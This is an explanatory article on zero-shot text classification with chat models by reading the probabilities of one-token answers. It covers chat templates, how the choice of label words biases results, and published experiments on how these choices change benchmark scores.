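# Zero-shot classification with chat models: chat templates, one-token answers and what the scores measure

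## How a chat model is made to classify with a single token

In zero-shot classification, a language model sorts texts into classes without having been trained for the task. The evaluator gives the model a written instruction and the item to classify, but no labelled examples. The classes can be almost anything a sentence can describe, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether an email is a phishing attempt, or which of 77 things a bank customer wants. With a chat model, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, the obvious method is to ask the question and read the reply. The evaluator can use less computation by asking for a one-word answer, such as Yes or No, stopping before the model writes anything, and choosing the class whose word has the highest probability of coming next.

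*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 92,000 questions, scores thirteen open models by reading probabilities at the answer token. Commercial services such as the OpenAI Decisions API now sell a similar product, which returns probabilities over a fixed list of options without generating text.

### Tokens, logits and the final position

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a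 hundred forward passes.

As the prompt passes through the layers, the network builds up an internal state, a long vector of numbers, at the position of each token. In the models discussed here, information flows only from left to right, so only the state at the last token can draw on the whole prompt. The final layer, called the output head, turns this state into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities are computed from these logits. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the head as a linear projection, meaning a matrix multiplication, applied to the state of the last token. An evaluator who reads the logits at any position other than the last token of the finished prompt gets a prediction of something else, such as the next word of the review.

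A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write z(t) for the logit of token t after the prompt x. Then

p(t | x) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(u), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this calculation for the word that follows "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to roughly 7.49. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

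Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own logits, because the shared denominator cancels: p(a | x) / p(b | x) = exp(z(a) − z(b)). An evaluator who only needs to know whether Yes is more probable than No can therefore compare their two logits and ignore the tens of thousands of other tokens.

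### Why a chat model needs a conversation

Developers train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on next-token prediction, using instructions paired with suitable responses. In the last stage, preference alignment, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model towards the preferred response in each pair.

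A chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, a guide to its software library for running open models. But the text used to tune it is laid out as messages, with control tokens marking where each message starts and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. These markers vary between models, even between two tuned from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

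During tuning, helpful replies followed one particular arrangement of markers, so a chat model predicts a helpful reply when that arrangement is in place. The chat template produces this arrangement from a list of messages. It ends with the generation prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the evaluator leaves out the generation prompt, the model may continue the user's message.

Moving from a base model to a chat model complicates classification by next token. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the method with an unfinished sentence, "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Hardly anything except an adjective fits after that colon, but a chat model's reply could open with either the bare answer or a full sentence that reaches the answer several words later.

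### The procedure in five steps

1. Write the instruction. The evaluator states the question, inserts the item and names the permitted answers. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompts which spell out the possible answers give better performance.
2. Apply the chat template. The software wraps the message in the model's own markers and ends with the generation prompt. The last token of the result is the final position. For the Qwen3 models in *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a paper on text embeddings that reads the same position, this token is a mere line break.
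3. Choose the label tokens. The evaluator assigns one token to each class, for example Yes to positive and No to negative. This assignment is the verbalizer. Chen and colleagues used yes and no for two-way questions, letters for multiple choice and the digits 0 to 9 for ordered scales.
4. Run one forward pass. The network processes the finished prompt and returns the logits at the final position. It generates no text.
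5. Compare the label tokens. The class whose token has the highest logit is the prediction.

In practice, the evaluator does the third step before or alongside the first, because the instruction has to name the words that will be scored. Models that always reason in writing before they answer need a change to the fourth step. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, Chen and colleagues let the reasoning run and read the label probabilities at the start of the final answer, which loses most of the saving from a one-token answer.

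As a formula, let C be the set of classes and v(c) the label token that the verbalizer assigns to class c. The decision rule is

ŷ = the class c in C for which p(v(c) | x) is largest.

The restricted choice takes the most probable label token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Softmax preserves order, so comparing logits gives the same answer as comparing probabilities. With two classes, the answer is Yes if the log-odds margin z(Yes) − z(No) is above zero and No if it is below. Many evaluators also apply softmax to the label tokens alone so that their scores add up to one, which changes the scores but not the predicted label. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) treats this renormalization as standard practice.

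The same method can give very different results on models of similar size. Aarab (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets. Each model received the text and a numbered or lettered list of class descriptions, and its answer was the option with the highest next-token probability. On the sentiment datasets, Qwen3-4B reached a macro F1 of 0.88 (a score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight), while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 0.46. Five of those six datasets have only two classes, so 0.46 is about as good as random guessing. The Llama model may be unable to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it seems at least as likely that something in the five steps suited it badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

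### A worked example

The following case is invented, numbers included. An evaluator wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One of them reads "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", and its true class is positive. The prompt asks whether the review is positive and tells the model to answer Yes or No. The verbalizer maps positive to Yes and negative to No. After the template and one forward pass, the next-token distribution at the final position looks like this:

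| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.55 |
| This | 0.25 |
| No | 0.09 |
| Yes | 0.06 |
| everything else | 0.05 |

The rule compares 0.06 with 0.09 and returns No. The log-odds margin, ln(0.06 / 0.09), is about −0.41, which is below zero, so it also gives No. The evaluator records a negative classification and marks it wrong.

That calculation ignores the two most probable tokens in the table, "The" and "This", which together hold 0.80 of the probability. Both look like the first word of a sentence, such as one that begins "The review is". "Yes" and "No" together hold 0.15. The model is therefore scored on a choice between two words it was unlikely to write at that point, and the sentence it would have written might have ended in either verdict.

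### Where the method came from

The parts of this procedure are older than chat models. The word "verbalizer" comes from Schick and Schütze (2020), *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. Their method uses masked language models, which fill a blank in a text and can use the words on both sides of it. A pattern turns the input into a cloze question, a text with exactly one blank, and a verbalizer maps each class to one word of the vocabulary. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one pattern added "All in all, it was" and a blank after the review, and the verbalizer mapped the ratings, from lowest to highest, to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". The score of a class was the model's score for its word in the blank, and softmax over the classes gave the probabilities. The decision rule above is the same, except that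 it uses the chat model's scores at the final position instead of a masked model's scores at the blank.

Schick and Schütze mainly wanted a better way to train with few labelled examples, and most of their results come from models they had trained further. As a baseline, they also reported results without this further training. On a news dataset with four topics, where guessing would get 25 per cent, the model's accuracy averaged 69.5 per cent across patterns and reached 79.4 per cent with the best one. On the five-star reviews, it averaged 33.8 per cent, where guessing would get 20 per cent.

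In the same year, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied option scoring to OpenAI's GPT-3, a large left-to-right model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared how likely the model made each possible completion, usually per token so that long options were not penalized for their length. For two-way classification, they gave the classes meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and treated the task as multiple choice. The paper also established terms that evaluators still use. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction.

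MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects, made the single-letter version familiar. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended every prompt with "Answer: " and took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the prediction. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent with up to five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7 per cent with none. The three smaller models stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

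The GPT-3 model in these experiments was a base model, and the prompts suited it because a letter is the natural next token after "Answer: ", especially when the prompt also includes five solved questions that each end in a letter. Evaluators later applied the comparison to chat models, where a template and the opening of a reply replace that cue.

### Why evaluators use it

The plainest reason to use a single token is that it saves computation, since each item takes one forward pass however long the model's full reply would have been. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared ways of getting labels and confidence scores from eleven open models on datasets with 3 to 151 classes. The methods that scored single-token labels needed one decoding step per item. Scoring full class names took more, since a name can be several tokens long, and another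 method had the model write ten replies to every item to see how often they agreed. These differences determine whether someone can afford to label a million customer messages or test thirty models on the same questions. The most accurate model in *System1-Arena*, Claude Opus 5.5, reasons before it answers and cost about seventy times as much as a fast model.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,500 graduate-level questions in computational mathematics, each with three options, and gives three reasons for ranking the options by probability. First, there is no text to parse, so an extraction program cannot miss a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Second, the scores do not depend on sampling settings, so a second run gives the same result. Third, the paper argues that explicit scores for every option should reduce the influence that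 the order and phrasing of the options have on generated answers.

The first reason matters more for some models than for others. Cook and Song counted the replies from which their program could extract no valid label, and within the Gemma 4 family the rate fell from 0.22 per cent for the smallest version to 0.01 per cent for the largest. The second reason is more an objection to random sampling than to written answers, because an evaluator can have the model write the most probable token at every step, which is very nearly repeatable. The third reason is the weakest for one-token answers, because models can be biased towards particular option letters whatever the question.

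Raimondi and colleagues also scored the full text of each option, such as "no stationary points", by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and dividing by the number of tokens. One advantage of a single label token is that it needs no such correction for length.

Both forms of scoring require the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open model can read. Raimondi and colleagues could not get them through the interfaces they used for closed models, so they told those models to write the number of the chosen option inside a tag and marked every malformed reply as wrong. Their results table therefore includes results from both methods, with 90.6 per cent for GPT-5 from written answers and 89.4 per cent for the open Qwen3-Coder 30B from option scores.

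## Putting the question into the chat template

The scores in the film-review example come from the last token of the prompt, and the chat template determines which token that is. As plain text, the prompt might read:

"Review: The plot drags, but the acting is superb. Is this review positive? Reply with Yes or No. Answer:"

A base model can continue this text as is, but for a chat model the evaluator normally wraps the text in the model's own markers.

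### One question, three strings

Each message in a chat has a role and content. The usual roles are system (standing instructions on how the model should behave), user and assistant. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the templates of five open models, and no two are the same. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, which opens every message with one marker and closes it with another. Llama 3.1 puts the role name between two header markers. Mistral puts the user's message between bracketed tags, Phi-3 uses a separate tag for each role, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:".

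The table below shows the parts of three versions of the film-review prompt. The two templated versions follow layouts printed in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one in ChatML and one with headers like those of Llama 3.

| Part of the string | Plain text | ChatML with a default system message | Llama 3 headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | nothing, or a start token | nothing | a start token |
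| System message | none | opening marker, the word "system", "You are a helpful assistant.", closing marker | none |
| Before the question | nothing | opening marker, the word "user", line break | the word "user" between two header markers, line breaks |
| Question | the review and the question | the same | the same |
| After the question | "Answer:" | closing marker, line break | end-of-turn marker |
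| Generation prompt | none | opening marker, the word "assistant", line break | the word "assistant" between two header markers, line breaks |
| **Final position** | **the colon after "Answer"** | **the line break after "assistant"** | **the line breaks after the assistant header** |

The markers are special tokens, meaning vocabulary entries that developers reserve for this purpose.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, inserts the system message in the ChatML column by default, so evaluators can easily overlook it. Two evaluators who both believe they used no system prompt may have sent different strings. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, distinguishes the system prompt, which is content, from the template, which only determines how to encode it. Reporting only that the evaluator used the chat template therefore doesn't specify the system message.

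All three strings contain the same question, but the model makes its prediction at a different point in each. Only the plain text has a cue for a bare answer right before that point.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

Several kinds of template mistake don't stop the program. The model still returns one logit for Yes and one for No, and the larger one still gives a label. Such mistakes are easier to notice in written replies, which one-token scoring doesn't produce. Raschka lists the typical symptoms: the model echoes the user, writes both sides of the conversation, leaks role markers into its text, ignores the system message or stops in the wrong place.

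Leaving out the generation prompt is probably the most damaging mistake. In ChatML, the string then ends just after the user's closing marker, where the natural next token is the marker that opens another message. Yes and No are both very improbable there, so their scores show only which is less improbable. Some formats, such as Mistral's, have no generation prompt. The reply directly follows the user's closing tag, so the setting that adds the prompt has no effect. Llama 3.1 does have an assistant header, although Hugging Face lists Llama among the formats without a generation prompt.

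The template usually writes the start token itself. If the evaluator first renders the template as text and then tokenizes that text, the tokenizer may add a second start token. According to Hugging Face, such duplicates hurt performance. The evaluator can avoid them by letting the template function produce the tokens directly, or by switching off automatic special tokens in the second step. Raschka lists empty output and unusual continuations as possible symptoms, and notes that the decoded prompt looks almost identical to the correct one. The evaluator therefore has to check the token IDs to find the mistake.

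Moving a prompt designed for base models into a chat template causes two further problems, both visible in the lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's open-source program for running standard benchmarks. The harness scores an answer by attaching it to the prompt with a delimiter, which is a space by default. When the evaluator turns on the chat template, the harness sets the delimiter to an empty string. An example in the harness's documentation asks what colour the sky is. Without a template, the harness scores a space and then "blue" after the cue "Answer:". With a template, it scores "blue" alone, directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

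The rule makes sense because a word inside a sentence follows a space, while the first word of a reply does not. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, so the rule matters for one-token scoring. Evaluators who write their own scoring code have to make the same change by hand. If they reuse the token number for Yes from an untemplated script, they will probably score the wrong token.

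In the same example, the cue "Answer:" stays at the end of the user's message, and the assistant marker separates it from the answer. In the plain prompt, the cue came immediately before the prediction and was the main reason a bare answer was likely. Now it ends a message that is already complete. The model can still use the cue, since the final position draws on the whole prompt, but the reply doesn't have to continue directly from it.

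The harness's gen_prefix option adds text such as "The answer is:" to the end of the prompt, after the assistant marker if there is a chat template. In Hugging Face's library, such a prefill requires a separate setting that continues the last message instead of starting a new one. Combining that setting with the generation prompt returns an error.

For models behind a commercial API, the harness supports multiple-choice scoring only through completion endpoints, which accept a finished string. Chat endpoints instead accept a list of messages and apply the template where the evaluator can't see it. The evaluator therefore has to apply the template locally and send the resulting string, which works only if the provider offers a completion endpoint that returns the probabilities.

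An evaluator can catch most of these mistakes by looking at the finished prompt once. Raschka recommends printing it with every line break visible, printing the tokens around each boundary, checking that start and end tokens appear only where they should, and letting the model write out replies to a few prompts. He also recommends recording the versions of both the template and the model, since either can change.

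### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a thinking block enclosed by two markers. The one-token method in its simple form doesn't work with these models. After an ordinary templated prompt, the next token is usually the block's opening marker or the first word of the reasoning, so the logits for Yes and No are read before the model has reached the point where it would answer.

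The evaluator can turn thinking off by setting enable_thinking to false in Qwen3's template. The template then writes an empty, closed thinking block after the assistant marker, so the final position comes after the block, where the answer should begin.

A prefill can have the same effect if the evaluator puts it in the ordinary `content` field, because text there closes the reasoning block before the model continues. Hugging Face's library keeps the reasoning in a separate field, called `reasoning_content` for Qwen and `thinking` for Gemma. If the evaluator puts "The answer is" in that field, the block stays open and the measured probabilities are for the next token of reasoning, not for the answer.

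The evaluator can instead let the model reason before answering, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-OSS. This tests the model the way people use it.

Switching the block off doesn't guarantee a direct answer. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, disabled thinking mode in all their runs with Qwen3 models and asked for only a final answer in a LaTeX box. Qwen3-32B often started to reason in ordinary prose anyway when it was given this request as a plain prompt. On the hardest of five levels of maths questions, 75.2 per cent of its replies reached the 50-token limit without a boxed answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased its accuracy on that level from 5.6 to 37.0 per cent.

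So a score taken with the block closed measures what the model can do without working anything out. That is probably close to its full ability when it judges the tone of a film review, but clearly not when a task has several steps. For those tasks, the score is a poor guide to the model's performance with reasoning switched on.

### What happens to the scores

The template changes a model's output even when the task has no right answer. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a test in which fourteen models each wrote 50 replies to the request "Write a metaphor about time." Most replies compared time to a river or a weaver when templates were used, but the metaphors were far more varied without them and also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Since a template shifts the whole distribution of replies, we should expect it to change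 the probabilities of label tokens too. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether that change favours the right label.

The best-known case for templates is Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), a community article that compared seven open chat models with and without their templates on IFEval. This test has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or replying in JSON. The template raised the scores of all seven models. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, 39 per cent, but remained the weakest. The confidence intervals were about three to four points either way, so the gains weren't noise. But chat tuning teaches models to follow instructions in a conversation, so IFEval is the test where the matching format is most likely to help. The article says the gains probably won't carry over to every benchmark.

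Later that year, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, reported the reverse. In *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, pankajmathur complained that the leaderboard, which had applied the chat template, gave the model orca_mini_v6_8b 1.38 out of 100 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. A run without the template gave 0.3564 out of 1. The two figures are probably on different scales, since random guessing among ten options would get about 10 per cent, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in scale.

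The organisers replied that the second run also lacked a setting that lays out solved examples as separate turns of the conversation. pankajmathur answered that IFEval contains no solved examples, and that the model had done just as badly there. It scored 1.11 out of 100 on the leaderboard, whereas without the template it scored 0.33 and 0.46 out of 1 on two of the test's measures. This seems a good answer, because when a model drops to almost nothing on both a test of knowledge and a test of instructions, something in the set-up has most likely broken. Perhaps the template stored with the model wasn't the format its developer had used in tuning, though nobody in the discussion established this.

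Etherll, in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, reported a similar drop for a variant of Qwen2.5-7B but gave no figures. The organisers replied that a model that comes with a template should be evaluated with it. That is a sensible default, but people who modify open models can easily inherit a template file without tuning the model on that format.

#### Experiments closer to classification

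*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) studies résumé scoring, which is closer to text classification than what IFEval tests or the leaderboard complaints cover. Chen and Xiao wrote 102 synthetic candidate profiles for 17 occupations, so they knew which candidates were stronger, and had each model score every résumé separately. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate got the higher score. With the native chat template, this share rose from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.321 to 0.551 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma-2-2B.

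The measure counts a tie as a failure. This may be why two of the figures without the template are so far below one half, and some of the gain with it could come from fewer ties. Even so, an evaluator who tested only the plain prompt would have concluded that the two smaller models were useless at the task. The template helped less with consistency. When Chen and Xiao reworded the résumés without changing the facts, the two Llama models reversed fewer decisions with the template than without it, but Gemma reversed more, 45.6 per cent with the template and 36.3 per cent without.

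Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested actual classification. Their models assigned descriptions of threats to 5G phone networks to one or more of six categories, such as spoofing and tampering. The models wrote their answers, up to 100 tokens, and the researchers read every reply. They measured F1, which balances missed categories against wrongly assigned ones, and counted the replies from which they could extract no usable answer. Five of the models had a chat template. These are the results without solved examples, with the model always writing its most probable token:

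| Model | F1 with template | F1 without | Unusable replies with template | Unusable replies without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 46.7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.8 | 48.8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5 | 40.0 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 53.3 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that templates have a mixed effect on F1 and generally help models keep to the requested format. In the zero-shot results alone, the template looks somewhat better, with a higher F1 for four of the five models. Much of the mixed effect on F1 comes from prompts with solved examples, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6 with the template and 68.8 without it. The exceptions on format also come from these prompts. With solved examples and random sampling, 70 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's replies were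 unusable with the template, against about 17 per cent without it.

However, the test has only six threats, so one unusable reply changes the rate by 17 points. F1 leaves out unusable replies, so the 40.0 for Llama-3.2-3B is based on just three threats. The finding on format is more believable, because the researchers also noticed that models without a template kept adding explanations after being told not to. But it applies only indirectly to one-token scoring. When the choice is restricted to Yes or No, a model that would have written something unusable still gets a label, so the evaluator can't see the problem.

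#### The study in which the template always hurt

The strongest evidence against templates comes from Westerhoff and colleagues. They tested the template to choose a prompt for their study of whether a model does better when it skips or repeats some of its layers. On a sample of 200 maths questions, the template lowered the accuracy of all six models they tried, with Qwen3-32B's accuracy falling from 40.0 to 1.0 per cent.

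That drop is less surprising given the prompt, which contains a solved example (1+1, with a boxed 2), then the real question, and ends with "Answer:". When the prompt is plain text, the obvious continuation is another boxed number. Inside a chat template, the whole prompt belongs to the user's message, and the model begins a new reply. If that reply starts with an explanation, it can reach the 50-token limit before the boxed answer and be marked wrong.

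Westerhoff and colleagues don't report how many of these replies were cut off by the token limit, but another experiment in their appendix, on 10,000 questions, provides much of the answer. In it they also tried a templated prompt that presents the solved example as a separate exchange, so that the model sees an earlier assistant reply containing only a boxed number. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the limit at 50 tokens throughout.

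| Model | Plain prompt, 200 questions | Same prompt in template, 200 questions | Plain prompt, 10,000 questions | Template with example as separate exchange, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
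| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

With the example in its proper place, Qwen3-32B does much better in the template than with the plain prompt, and LLaMA-3.2-3B does about equally well with either. Almost all of their replies now contain a box. The short limit, combined with a prompt whose cue and example were in the wrong turn, probably caused the two collapses. The template itself can't have caused them.

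That doesn't explain everything. Westerhoff and colleagues also ran a version in which they opened the box for the model, so every reply had one. Five of the six models still scored one to four points lower than with the plain prompt. This gap may not be due to the template either, because the two prompts differ in wording and the researchers graded the replies with different programs. Still, it's a reason not to dismiss the result entirely. But on a second set of maths questions, with the original prompt, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the template on two of five difficulty levels. Some of the differences in the small sample are also only half a point, which is one question out of 200.

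The same problem affects one-token classification, because reading only the first token is equivalent to a one-token limit. With a limit that short, any reply that begins with an explanation fails, whereas at 50 tokens only long explanations cause a failure. Westerhoff and colleagues could see the failure because the box they looked for was missing. In the film-review example, the evaluator recorded a No, which hid the failure.

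### When to use the template and when to leave it out

Evaluators should use the chat template by default when making a claim about how well a chat model classifies. People use the model in this format, and the two experiments closest to zero-shot classification mostly favour it. Evaluators should also rewrite the prompt to suit the template, removing any answer cue that the template would separate from the answer, and check that the template is the model's own.

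Leaving out the chat template is defensible when some of the models being compared don't have one. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) scored 30 open models on multiple-choice quiz questions. It ran its main experiments without templates because some of the models had none, and reported the templated results separately. A similar argument applies when a comparison includes both base and chat models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models descend from one another, found that its predictions were 1 to 3 per cent more accurate without templates, and argues that a shared plain format is fairer. But that experiment didn't involve classifying texts, and even a fair format can understate what the chat model can do.

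Habit also plays a part. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers tune chat models, scoring by probability is more common when evaluating pretraining, while checking written answers is standard after tuning. One-token scoring of a chat model applies the pretraining method to a tuned model, so neither practice supplies an obvious rule about the template.

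Choosing whichever format scores higher on the test questions is hard to defend. It uses the labels, so the result is no longer strictly zero-shot, and it favours the models for which the evaluator tried more variants. If it's really unclear which format to use, it's better to choose one on a small separate sample, or to run both and publish both scores. The second run takes very little compute, because each item needs only one forward pass.

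## Choosing the words or letters that stand for the classes

The chat template determines where the reply begins, and the evaluator chooses which words or letters to score there. For the film review, three verbalizers are common. The evaluator can ask "Is this review positive?" and compare Yes with No, ask whether the review is positive or negative and compare those two words, or list "A. positive" and "B. negative" and compare the letters.

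With Yes and No, the model has to judge a statement about the review, so any general tendency to agree or disagree affects the score. Class names avoid this, but they can be several tokens long, and the model may split probability between a name and its synonyms. Letters are short and have no synonyms, but the model has to match each letter to its class, and it may favour A over B whatever the review says. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) measured this effect by swapping the letters that stood for True and False while keeping the statement fixed. The effect was so large that the researchers randomized the assignment in all their experiments. Using letters also lowered the accuracy of Cook and Song's models by 3 to 6 points on average.

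Yes and No have an advantage when a text can belong to several classes, because the evaluator can ask about each class separately. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, did this with diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. When a single prompt contained an answer slot for every class, the model gave a positive answer in the first slot for 99.4 per cent of the texts in an emotion dataset. Asking about each class separately removed this effect and raised macro-F1 on a Reuters news dataset from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100, but it requires one run of the model per class.

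### How much the question's wording matters

Switching from class names to Yes and No can change a large share of the answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models the same questions about legal texts in five wordings. The neutral wording offered two class names, such as Valid and Void, while others asked for Yes or No, as in "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" On the seven English tasks, the plain Yes/No question increased the number of answers for the second class by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B chose the second class for 479 of 3,394 texts with class names and for 1,391 with Yes or No. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

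Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results for the "disagree" question don't support this. In that question, "No" stands for the first class, which Llama-3.1-8B chose 2,915 times in the neutral wording. A lean towards the word should have raised that number, but the model answered "No" only 1,390 times. All five models answered "No" less often than they had chosen the first class in the neutral wording. They moved away from the first class in both wordings, which looks more like a lean against endorsing the statement, or trouble with the double negative. The neutral wording is not a perfect baseline, because it always named the first class first.

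*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that models tend to oppose the statement they are given. When models had to answer Yes or No instead of giving a rating, their support for a set of value statements fell from 74.5 to 60.7 per cent. The researchers fitted separate terms for opposing the statement and for preferring one answer word, and only the term for opposing the statement was clearly different from zero.

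Newer models vary more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas, and also varied the labels and the order of the printed answers. This separates a pull towards a word from a pull towards a position on the page or towards the affirmative verdict. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.70 on the answer word (towards No) and almost none on the verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull on the word, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Replacing Yes and No with letters would therefore help with the first model's bias but not the second's. However, moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, and a pull of this size may not change the label of a clearly favourable review.

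A lean toward one answer doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one of Braun's contract tasks, Mistral-Small-24B had wrongly assigned the first class to 40 texts, and a wording that produced more No answers made it more accurate. In another task, Llama-3.3-70B had made only nine such errors, and a similar change made it less accurate. The wording can therefore change accuracy without changing how well the model tells the classes apart.

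The choice between True/False and Yes/No can affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports an experiment with GPT-3.5 on true-or-false questions made from 300 school maths problems. Replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" lowered accuracy by 15 and 26.67 points in two set-ups. When the prompt told the model to solve the problem first, the drop was about 0.33 points, or one question. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but this difference is relevant to one-token answers because they leave no room for solving the problem first.

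An evaluator can check whether a model leans toward Yes or No by asking each question in a plain and a negated form. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses such pairs and reports the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose right answer is Yes and one for those whose right answer is No, so a model that always answers Yes scores zero.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

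With lettered options, the symbols themselves are also a choice. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and changed only the format of the option labels. The prompt told the model, for example, to pick A, B, C or D and to reply with only the letter. The models wrote their answers, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched the right symbol exactly. These are the averages in per cent:

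| Option labels | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Replies with a permitted label, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 42.2 | 22.3 | 51.2 |
| Numbers | 63.1 | 35.5 | 98.8 |
| Roman numerals | 32.6 | 20.2 | 44.1 |

The last column explains most of the gap. Almost half of the replies to lettered questions weren't a permitted letter, so they were marked wrong regardless of their content. Many were numerals, and when Lim and Lim accepted these too, the number of models with more than 80 per cent acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13. The larger Phi-3 model scored 0 per cent on MMLU with letters and 63.6 per cent with numbers. Scores varied little for models that kept to the format. For example, the 32B Qwen model scored 79.9 per cent with letters, 79.6 with numbers and 78.7 with Roman numerals.

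In a further test, Lim and Lim left the options blank, so the prompt contained only a question and four labels. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The models averaged 23.3 per cent with numbers, but only 13.9 with letters and 13.0 with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim take this as evidence that the models can't follow even a simple instruction. That seems too strong, because a model that sees a question about the organ that collects urine and four empty options might reasonably write "bladder". But that possibility doesn't explain why the same models complied when the labels were numbers.

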